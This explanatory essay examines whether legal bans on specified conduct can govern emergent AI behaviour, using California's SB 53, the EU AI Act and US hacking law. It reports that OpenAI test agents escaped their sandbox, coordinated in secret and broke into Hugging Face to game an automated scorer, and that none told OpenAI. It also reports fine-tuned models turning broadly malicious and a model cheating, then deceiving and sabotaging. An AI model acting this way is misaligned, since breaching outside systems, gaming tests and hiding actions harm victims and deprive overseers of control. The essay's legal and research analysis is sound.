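# Whether legal bans on specified behaviour can govern the emergent behaviour of AI systems

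## What a legal ban contains, and what makes behaviour emergent

Most laws that control conduct forbid acts that a legislature has described beforehand, such as entering a building without permission, selling medicine without a licence, or agreeing with a competitor on prices. Such a law is a stated-conduct ban. It suits people and companies, who can read the description and usually know when they are doing what it forbids. It suits artificial intelligence (AI) systems less well, because developers train them on large amounts of data instead of writing out everything they should do, and the trained systems sometimes behave in ways that nobody specified. Lawyers and computer scientists call such behaviour emergent, and some doubt that rules written for anticipated acts can control it.

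### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. (An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal, using software tools.) According to OpenAI (2026), the test prompted its models to attempt advanced hacking inside a closed environment, to measure how capable they were. For the same reason, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such work and left off the filters that block it in its products. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models had been told to hack, but nobody had told them to leave the test environment or enter another company's servers.

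The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the episode. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to write to one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up work. About 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events in the attacker's log. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, says the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. METR's counts are approximate. There was so much material that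 the investigators had to use AI tools to read much of it, and they found those tools often unreliable.

OpenAI and METR give different accounts of the motive. OpenAI wrote in July that its models were trying to get the test's solutions. A month later METR, which had more than a thousand transcripts, concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. An unintended fault in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and those agents were looking for a way to pass anyway. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one agent's recorded reasoning, which called the attack "outside intended scope" but justified continuing on the grounds that the task was impossible and other agents were doing it. Only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

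### The parts of a ban

A hypothetical trespass rule provides that no person may knowingly enter a building without the owner's permission. It has an addressee (any person), an act (entering), a mental element (knowing), and circumstances that turn an ordinary act into a forbidden one (a building, an owner, no permission). The mental element is the state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness, that a law requires before someone is in breach. Some laws instead impose strict liability, which does not depend on intent or carelessness. Many bans also require a result. For example, a harsher trespass rule might apply only if the intruder causes damage.

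If we stretch "building" to cover a company's computers, the rule and the intrusion line up like this:

| Element | In the trespass rule | In the Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Any person, which in law includes a company | OpenAI is a legal person; its agents are not |
| Act | Entering | The agents entered; OpenAI designed and started the test |
| Mental element | Knowing that one is entering without permission | One agent's reasoning called the attack out of scope; OpenAI, on California's account, claims to have learned of it days later |
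| Circumstances | Someone else's building, no permission | Another company's servers, no permission |
| Result | None required | Access to internal datasets and credentials |

A human burglar meets every row of the table alone. Here the agents perform the act, the company has legal personality, and it is arguable whether either has the mental element. Lawyers close gaps like this by attribution, which makes an event count as the act of a particular person or company. They do this routinely for employees, but it is less settled whether they can do it for software that departs from its instructions. In *Asking "Whodunnit?" in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Floridi (2019) asks at what point the human actor becomes "delinked" from the criminal act. He also reports that King, Aggarwal and colleagues' literature review, *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (2019), found that crimes involving AI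 could undermine existing models of liability.

Legislators can also write rules that don't ban stated conduct. An outcome-based rule applies when a specified result occurs, whatever conduct produced it. For example, it could make a company pay whenever its agents end up inside someone else's system. A purpose-based rule depends on an aim, either the aim of the rule itself or the aim for which someone makes or uses a system. A law against building software to break into systems depends on the second kind of aim. A process duty requires someone to assess risks, test, monitor, keep records or report, but leaves open which acts and results will follow. A requirement to watch hacking agents closely while they run is a process duty.

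### What "emergent" means

For legal purposes, emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody specified and that arises from training, from the pursuit of a goal or from interaction between systems. Philosophers define emergence more strictly. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) considers a system of small parts in which a rule determines how the parts change from one moment to the next. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from that rule and the outside conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step.

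Bedau's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell survives if two or three were. These are the only rules, yet one pattern of five living cells throws off debris and moving shapes in every direction. Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it would grow for ever except by running the game.

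Every cell obeys the rule at every step, so nothing here is mysterious. Bedau contrasts weak emergence with strong emergence, in which a whole acquires causal powers that do not come from its parts, an idea he finds "uncomfortably like magic". He also denies that weak emergence merely reflects our ignorance, since even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to simulate the system. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, reports the philosopher Wilson's objection that a definition based on what one can derive can only describe the limits of knowledge. A court does not need to settle that dispute, because on either view the behaviour has ordinary causes and someone may discover it by running the system, which is roughly what a developer does in testing.

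The legal definition is wider than Bedau's because it does not depend on whether the behaviour could have been derived. Suppose an engineer could have worked out by hand that a program would misbehave, but nobody did. The misbehaviour still counts as emergent in the legal sense if nobody specified it and it arose in one of the three ways.

Daria Kim, in Max Planck Law's *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?* (2024), applies the philosophy of emergence to neural networks, the layered arrays of numbers inside today's AI systems. Kim concludes that a network's ability to make predictions is weakly emergent, since its numbers and the mathematical rules governing them determine that ability completely. Kim worries that the word "emergence" easily leads people to think a system has acquired "a mind of its own", and that lawyers then puzzle over the machine's agency when they should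 be working out how to treat human causes that have become more numerous and more remote. Kim was writing about single networks that output numbers, which are very different from 700 agents trading messages. The warning still applies to those agents, because OpenAI picked the models, set the goal, built the test environment and took off the filters, and all of those decisions are poorly described as emergent.

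### Behaviour that arises from training

The best-documented laboratory case of emergent behaviour is emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that already behaved acceptably, and trained it further (fine-tuned it) on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists examples in which it told users to electrocute themselves, proposed violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for the eradication of humanity. The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance, as summarised in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026).

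In a control experiment, Betley's team fine-tuned a model on the same flawed code, presented as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The model seems to have picked up the apparent intent behind the code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) soon extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They produced the effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. They also produced it through reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer and is given no bad examples to copy. Because a score carries so little information, they suspect that the training draws on something the model already contains. They found a pattern of activity inside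 GPT-4o, which they call a "toxic persona", that they could strengthen to cause misalignment or weaken to suppress it.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such patterns in a million web documents of the kind developers use for training. They retrieved recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. If they are right, people wrote the source material for the misbehaviour, which would be an unusually literal example of Kim's point about hidden human causes.

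The effect is real, but much about it remains unsettled. Nadaf, working with a smaller open model, could not reproduce Betley's finding that insecure code causes more misalignment than the "educational" version. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and models fine-tuned on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time, though a finer measurement at the first training step did find a difference in the expected direction. Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment with about 200 harmless examples. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similarly quick recovery in a different model, but their good answers were longer than their bad ones, and most of the rapid recovery vanished once they evened out the lengths. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets, once each. They report that models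 with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment can go wrong in quite different ways, and that researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread.

It is also unclear how often this happens when a developer is not trying to cause it. Wang and colleagues got broad misalignment from ordinary human-written data only when the model was already slightly misaligned or had become slightly incoherent. But The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports an experiment at Anthropic, another leading developer, in which a model learned to cheat on real programming exercises and drifted into deception and sabotage. Researchers had planted hints about how to cheat, so this result was not entirely accidental either.

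Emergent behaviour is awkward to legislate for because what a model does can differ greatly from what it was trained on. A ban on training a model to recommend violence would not have covered Betley's fine-tune, because its training data contained only code.

### Goals and interaction

A well-trained system can surprise its makers too, if they give it a goal and leave the means open. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, imagines a self-driving hybrid car that teaches itself to run as efficiently as possible. It learns that it is most efficient when it starts the day with a full battery. One night the owners forget to plug it in, so the car runs its petrol engine in the closed garage to charge the battery, and the family suffocates. OpenAI also left the means open for the Hugging Face agents. It specified a test to pass but never specified using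 an outside company to pass it.

Emergent behaviour can also come from interaction between systems, even when no single system does much by itself. In METR's account, one agent became a kind of foreman. It sent out hundreds of assignments, perhaps a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active, and the recipients passed parts of the work on to others. Some agents put their own task at risk by running experiments to gain information for the group. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

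An earlier example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when high-speed trading programs destabilised the American stock market and the Dow Jones index dropped 10% within minutes, according to an article in Communications of the ACM. Pricing programs that learn not to undercut one another are a less dramatic example. Paz (2025) argues more generally in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that discrimination, exclusion and market distortion may result from the way a model interacts with its input data, the incentives of the institution running it and its users' habits, even if each of these would often be harmless alone. The paper is a policy brief that relies on complex systems theory and includes no measured cases, so it is better evidence that such harm is possible than that it is common.

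These sources combine in practice. The Hugging Face attack had a goal and was carried out by a crowd, and METR notes that one of the models involved was unusually persistent, which suggests that training also played some part.

### Emergent, unforeseen, unforeseeable

Writers on AI and law often use "emergent", "unforeseen" and "unforeseeable" interchangeably. Whether behaviour is emergent depends on how it came about. It is unforeseen if the people involved did not actually expect it, and unforeseeable if they could not reasonably have expected it. That last judgement usually decides a lawsuit.

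The article in Communications of the ACM, by a professor of tort law (the law of civil wrongs), explains why with a 1954 case from Washington State. A company that demolishes a building with explosives is liable if the vibrations bring down a nearby parking garage, even if it followed the best practice of its trade. But the court held that the company is not liable if the vibrations lead mink on a nearby farm to eat their young. Even under strict liability, the professor writes, the injured party must show that the defendant could foresee at least the category of harm. A maker of driverless cars can foresee collisions, but perhaps not carbon monoxide poisoning in a garage, in which case the family's relatives would recover nothing.

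How predictable emergent behaviour is depends largely on how broadly it is described. Hardly anyone could have predicted that hundreds of agents would converge on Hugging Face on a particular weekend in July. It was much easier to predict that agents trained to hack, with their filters off, might hack something they should not. Hugging Face said the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27 to suspicious activity by agents using an improvised message board, and that the staff on call saw no need to stop the evaluation. California alleges in its complaint that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". This is one side's claim in a lawsuit, but the June alert makes it hard to dismiss, and it could be true even if the behaviour was fully emergent.

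Emergent behaviour also becomes more foreseeable with time. In early 2025 a developer could honestly have said that nobody expected training on insecure code to make a model give advice about electrocution. That excuse is much weaker after Betley's experiment and the many that followed it.

### The argument against stated-conduct bans

With these terms in place, the case against stated-conduct bans has four premises:

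1. A ban covers only the conduct that it describes.
2. It binds only someone who did the act, usually with a given mental element.
3. There must be an act to forbid, yet some harms arise from many acts that are each lawful.
4. Someone must detect a breach and prove it.

According to this argument, bans on specified conduct cannot govern emergent behaviour because nobody could describe the behaviour beforehand and nobody did it in the sense the law requires. There may also be no single act to point to, and the evidence may be impossible to gather.

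Versions of this argument are common in the literature, though few writers state all of it. Paz objects that laws sorting AI systems into risk classes assume someone can list the harms in advance. Calo worries about the second premise: "Something goes wrong, but there's no perpetrator", because nobody intended the behaviour. Jack Balkin, in the abstract of *The Path of Robotics Law*, says that emergent behaviour makes it difficult to distribute rights and responsibilities among human beings when machines cause harm, which is a weaker claim than saying the law cannot do it.

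Any one of the argument's obstacles is enough to block a given ban in a given case. But the conclusion that bans "cannot govern" emergent behaviour is very strong. It means that every emergent behaviour meets at least one obstacle that no drafting can remove, so a single ban that plainly worked would refute it. A defender could make the weaker claim that bans leave too much uncovered, which is more plausible and has to be argued law by law. The conclusion also depends on what "govern" means, because a ban might fail to punish anyone after the event and still make developers more careful beforehand, or it might punish someone without making developers more careful.

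Premise 1 is close to a truism, and it proves less than it seems to. Emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody specified for the system, but a legislature may still have described it. The trespass rule doesn't mention AI agents, message boards or test scores, yet "enter without permission" describes what happened to Hugging Face. The premise matters where a ban describes behaviour narrowly, or where no legislator has thought of that kind of harm.

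The intrusion causes trouble for a stated-conduct ban at premise 2, as the middle rows of the table suggest. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies, told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing on purpose, it would likely have been a crime under American hacking law. Without that purpose, it is not obvious whether the same act would be a crime.

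Premise 3 hardly applies to the Hugging Face case, where anyone could point to the break-ins. It applies much more strongly to cases like the flash crash, where each program may have been placing legal trades.

As for premise 4, Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days and used its own AI tools to reconstruct it from the log. But the company still did not know whose models had attacked it when it published its account on July 16. OpenAI released its statement five days later.

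## Why lists of forbidden conduct miss new behaviour

A ban on specified conduct covers only the conduct it describes, so its drafters have to describe behaviour before they see it. Legal theorists were debating how well this can work long before anyone regulated AI, mostly using examples about parks and restaurants.

### Doubtful words and ill-fitting words

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discusses a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car with an electric motor. Hart called this uncertainty in general words "open texture", and he thought that careful drafting could reduce it but never remove it. Legislators do not know every combination of facts that will arise, and this leaves their own aim partly undecided. The people who banned vehicles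 wanted a quiet park, but they never considered whether they would give up some quiet for the pleasure of children with toy cars, so a judge has to make that choice when a case arises.

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Frederick Schauer describes how a clearly worded rule can still fail. Suppose a restaurant owner bans dogs because one annoyed the customers. The ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out a quiet old dog that would annoy nobody, and under-inclusive because it lets in a screeching parrot. Schauer argues that anyone who wants the benefits of a rule must accept some wrong results, even when the rule is well drafted. If the owner made an exception every time the ban failed to serve its purpose, only the purpose would be left, and staff would be back to judging each animal on its merits.

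Both problems are likely to be worse for emergent behaviour, because drafters choose their words with known cases in mind. A description that fits human intruders may fit a large group of software agents badly, and nobody can measure the misfit until the agents act.

### When a rule is worth writing

The usual alternative is a standard. A rule settles beforehand what people may not do, such as drive at over 50 km/h. A standard, such as a ban on driving unreasonably fast, leaves a court to decide afterwards which conduct broke it. Louis Kaplow, an American law professor and economist, compared the costs of the two in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule costs more to draft, because someone has to investigate the subject and settle the details in advance. A standard costs more each time it matters, because people need more legal advice to predict what it forbids and courts need longer to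 apply it. If n is the number of cases, a rule is cheaper when:

drafting cost of rule + n × cost per case under rule < drafting cost of standard + n × cost per case under standard

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs $200,000 to draft and $1,000 per case, while a standard costs $20,000 to draft and $10,000 per case. The two break even at 20 cases. Now compare one behaviour that recurs 1,000 times with 1,000 different behaviours that each occur once and so need a rule each:

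| | One behaviour, 1,000 times | 1,000 behaviours, once each |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | $200,000 + 1,000 × $1,000 = $1.2 million | 1,000 × $200,000 + 1,000 × $1,000 = $201 million |
| One standard | $20,000 + 1,000 × $10,000 = $10.02 million | $20,000 + 1,000 × $10,000 = $10.02 million |

A rule costs about an eighth as much as a standard for the recurring behaviour, but about twenty times as much for the thousand single behaviours. Emergent behaviour resembles the single behaviours when it first appears, so Kaplow's calculation favours standards for it. The $201 million figure understates the cost of rules because it assumes that the drafters guess all thousand behaviours correctly. Real drafters would pay for many rules about things that never happen and would still miss some that do. The calculation may also understate the cost of standards, because one standard may not suit a thousand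 different behaviours. But even if each behaviour needed its own standard, the total would be $30 million.

Standards lose some of their advantage over rules as a behaviour becomes familiar. Many people use copies of the same model, so a behaviour that surprised everyone the first time may soon occur thousands of times, and by then writing a rule takes less work than judging each case under a standard. Courts can also supply some of the rules because, as Kaplow pointed out, a decision about what a standard means for one kind of case can serve as a rule for later ones.

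Kaplow also objected to the common complaint that rules fit individual cases less well than standards. He argued that people who make this complaint tend to compare a simple rule with a complicated standard, when a legislature can also write a complicated rule. His objection is fair where the drafters know the complications, but it doesn't help much with complications that nobody has met yet.

### California's list of incidents

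California's main law on advanced AI, known by its bill number, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It mostly imposes duties to publish and report, but its reporting duty depends on a list of described events, just as a ban depends on a list of described acts. A developer of the largest models must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

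| Event in the statute | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or removes a frontier model's weights (the numbers set by training) without authority, and death or bodily injury results | The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and nobody suffered injury |
| A "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm | No deaths, and nothing close to the required $1 billion of damage |
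| The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody suffered injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable on every point |

The definition of catastrophic risk covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be helping to make weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight", or evading the control of its developer or user. California's legislators had therefore described an unsupervised cyberattack by an escaped model about nine months before OpenAI's agents carried one out,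 but the intrusion fell outside the definition because it did too little damage.

The clause on deception is harder to apply and is an example of open texture. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, read the exclusion more narrowly. The wording supports them, because it covers tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. They are less sure that the agents deceived anyone, since the agents may simply have used every available means of solving the task. They think the hardest element to satisfy is materially increased catastrophic risk, because the intrusion caused no injuries and little financial loss. That seems debatable, since the statute names unsupervised cyberattacks as one route to catastrophe, and hundreds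 of agents joining such an attack is at least some evidence about that risk.

The state took a narrow view of what must be reported. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Arnold and Llerena also object that the definition is circular in practice. Often nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether an incident points to greater danger, without the details a report would supply. But the developer has to report only if the answers are yes. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the gap exists in three states.

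An earlier draft of SB 53 would probably have covered the intrusion. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) sets out the July text, which counted loss of control if it caused "damage to rights in money or property", with no minimum amount. Hugging Face's costs in responding to the attack might well have qualified. The deception clause did not yet mention catastrophic risk. Legislators had foreseen this kind of event, but they negotiated it out of the list. By September, when the committee analysed the bill again, they had limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", one of several changes made to address opposition.

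Several of the people involved now want to change the law, California's SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong. By September he was saying that Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August it asked the state to amend the law "to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

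SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These definitions determine who has to comply. The department has no duty to reconsider which incidents the law covers, so any change there depends on the legislature acting on its own initiative.

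### The European list

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, originally prohibited eight practices, including some kinds of manipulative AI and the use of emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Article 5 does not forbid practices outside its list, though they may break other laws or trigger other duties under the Act.

The European Commission must assess once a year whether the list of prohibited practices needs changing and report to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Commission can add or remove entries in the Act's separate list of high-risk uses by its own decision, but changing the prohibitions requires full legislation. The Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) sets two conditions for seeking a new prohibition: the practice must undermine EU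 values or fundamental rights without falling under Article 5, and other EU laws must leave a gap.

The Commission issued that report, the first review, on May 20, 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. It had consulted the member states, most of which saw no need for changes. It had also received 547 responses to a public consultation and sorted through 3,791 AI incidents from an OECD database. The incidents dated from January 2024 to May 2025, so the newest were nearly a year old when the report came out.

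The Commission identified one potential gap, concerning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. It concluded that the existing bans on manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities could not cover these systems, because the systems "do not manipulate children and victims" into harmful behaviour. This is under-inclusion of the kind Schauer described, because the bans are clearly worded but narrowly exclude a serious harm. Beyond this gap, the Commission considered it too early to judge, since the prohibitions had applied only since February 2025 and authorities could not yet enforce them.

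One member state suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could harm critical infrastructure or compromise databases. The Commission replied that other EU laws, including a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, seemed to cover the danger adequately, and it marked the subject for further monitoring. About two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The suggested ban might not have applied to them, because it would have depended on their developer's intent.

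The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the AI Act to ban systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A companion entry covers child sexual abuse material. A developer breaks the ban by putting a system on the market if its intended purpose is to produce such material, or if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without significant technical modification. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making the material.

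This wording combines a rule with a standard. The list defines the forbidden output quite precisely, even excluding cartoonish bodies and mere changes of background or contrast, but a court or regulator must judge afterwards whether the safeguards were reasonable. The preamble offers some guidance, saying that safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The ban can therefore apply to a model that produces intimate images even if its developer never specified that it should. Within limits, a list can cover emergent behaviour if the drafters know what kind of output to worry about.

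The change took just over a year once there was a bill to include it in. The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025, mainly to simplify the AI Act. Michael McNamara, an MEP who helped steer the bill through Parliament, called the ban "a key part of the Parliament's mandate" in remarks reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Parliament adopted the text on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives July 24 as the publication date and December 2 as the date the new bans start to apply.

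The delay was much longer when measured from the harm. The incidents behind the Commission's finding occurred between 18 months and almost three years before the ban applied. DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, had already appeared in 2019, nearly two years before the Commission first proposed the AI Act, so legislators could have put the practice on the original list. Such images are also an easy test for a list because, unlike emergent behaviour, they are usually something the user asked for.

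Schrepel (2025) argues in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* that delays like this are built in. He scored eight EU digital laws against fourteen criteria of adaptability and found that most require data to be collected on their effects but rarely specify what finding would force a revision. He also says that only the Commission can start a revision of any of the eight. He calls even the AI Act's yearly reviews "glacial" and concludes that "emergence defeats prediction". The history of the intimate-image ban supports his point about speed. It gives less support to his claim about the Commission, since McNamara's account suggests that Parliament pushed the ban into a bill with a different main purpose. Neither this gap nor the one in SB 53 is a good example of prediction failing, because legislators could have described both harms, and those in California had already done so.

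### What lists do well

The oldest argument for lists is fair notice, the principle that people should be able to find out what the law forbids before they act. For crimes, most legal systems go further and hold that there is no crime without a prior law. The European Convention on Human Rights forbids convicting someone of an act that was not criminal at the time, and the US Constitution bars retroactive criminal laws. A legislature that adds an emergent behaviour to a criminal list can therefore punish the next occurrence but not the one that prompted the change. Most lawyers would accept this gap in deterrence to preserve fair notice.

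Notice of what is banned also matters for companies when the penalties are large. A breach of Article 5 can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The omnibus regulation cites clarity for developers and deployers as one reason for its explicit ban, and it defends the ban's effect on free expression partly by saying that the ban is closely tailored. A general prohibition on degrading uses of AI would have been harder to defend as closely tailored.

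If a legislature adds a catch-all to a list in a criminal law, American courts may strike it down as too vague. One federal law imposed longer sentences on people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. It named burglary, arson, extortion and crimes using explosives, then added any crime that "otherwise involves" conduct presenting a serious risk of injury. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the catch-all because it gave people no fair notice and invited arbitrary enforcement. The Court objected mainly because judges had to imagine the typical version of each crime. It said it did not doubt laws that apply a standard of "substantial risk" to what someone actually did, so the decision does not rule out standards.

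Lists also make it easier to treat like cases alike. Two courts are more likely to disagree about the same facts when asked whether an agent behaved unreasonably than when asked whether it accessed a server without permission. Once a harm is familiar, listing it also makes enforcement easy. Before December 2026, a regulator who wanted to use Article 5 against a nudification app had to argue that the app manipulated or exploited somebody. Now the regulator can run the app and check the images it produces.

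The same feature helps developers, although they cannot make their model comply just by deciding that it will. They can test for a listed output by prompting the model thousands of times and counting how often the output appears. To test for "unreasonable" behaviour in the same way, they would first have to decide what the word means, which amounts to writing their own list.

### Broader descriptions

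Legislators could cover more new behaviour by describing conduct more broadly. A ban on "any unauthorised access to a computer system", like the trespass rule, would cover the Hugging Face intrusion without mentioning AI. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, already uses wording nearly that broad, and it fits the intrusion even though it predates modern language models.

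But broad words also cover a great deal that nobody wants to punish. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), prosecutors had used the Act against a police officer who took money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to use for his work. The Supreme Court rejected their reading of the phrase "exceeds authorized access", pointing out that it would also make criminals of employees who break company policy by reading the news on a work computer. Software agents make the problem worse, since they may visit thousands of websites a day, many with terms that forbid automated visitors. Whether such a visit is "unauthorised" is as unclear as whether Hart's toy car is a vehicle, so the broader ban moves the doubt to a different word without removing it.

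A broad ban also covers only one kind of conduct. A ban on all unauthorised access, for example, does not cover a car that fills its owners' garage with exhaust fumes or a model that advises people to electrocute themselves. To cover those as well, a legislature would have to adopt a standard, such as a prohibition on causing unreasonable harm.

The trade-off is easier for reporting duties, because a needless report does much less harm than a wrongful conviction. Arnold and Llerena propose that light duties should cover a wide range of events, including unexpected behaviour and safety failures that hurt nobody, and that legislatures should save narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures. According to KQED, OpenAI disclosed in July that another unreleased model had escaped its closed environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A light duty might cover such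 an event, but under SB 53's harm thresholds the company probably did not have to report it to the state.

They also want agencies to be able to revise the definitions, so that the list can change without a new statute. In Kaplow's calculation, this lowers the cost of drafting. If an agency could add an entry for $50,000 instead of $200,000, a rule would become cheaper than a standard at the fourth case instead of the twenty-first. The new entry would still come too late for the first case, and there are limits on how much power to define crimes a legislature can give an agency.

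Criminal laws usually make broad descriptions of forbidden conduct tolerable by also requiring a mental element, such as intent. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. This requirement protects a person who logs into the wrong account by mistake, but it may also protect a company whose AI agents break into a computer without anyone at the company intending it.

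## Bans that require intent or knowledge

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is a fair test of premise 2, that a ban binds only someone who did the act, usually with a particular state of mind. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) writes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to act because AI agents strain this assumption.

### What the hacking law requires

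The Act contains several offences. The four that matter here combine conduct and states of mind in different ways:

| Offence | Conduct | Mental element for the conduct | Mental element for the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond it, and obtaining information | Intent | No damage needed |
| Intentional damage | Sending a program, code or command that causes damage | Knowledge | Intent |
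| Reckless damage | Accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage | Intent | Recklessness |
| Damage and loss | Accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss | Intent | None |

All four concern a "protected computer", which in practice means almost any computer connected to the internet. Victims can also sue. According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a victim suing someone for obtaining information must show that the person intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation and obtained information, and that there was at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

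Most of the Act's requirements are easy to match to the Hugging Face intrusion, in which the agents reached internal datasets without permission. The Act counts the cost of responding to an attack as loss, so Hugging Face's investigation probably passed the $5,000 threshold quickly. Damage is more doubtful, because the Act defines it as impairing the integrity or availability of data or systems, and copying a dataset leaves the original intact. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), thinks the lack of real damage helps OpenAI, but the offence of obtaining information doesn't require damage.

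The remaining question is whether anyone at OpenAI acted "intentionally". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Someone at OpenAI would therefore have had to know that the agents were inside another company's servers while they were still there. OpenAI says it found out days later. The June 27 alert concerned an improvised message board, and knowing that agents are writing to one another falls far short of knowing that they will attack Hugging Face.

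Prosecutors who can't prove knowledge can sometimes prove wilful blindness instead. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court described this as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation. Staff who looked at an alert and misjudged it don't fit that description, but a company that switched off its monitoring because it feared what it might find would fit it much better.

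### The Morris worm

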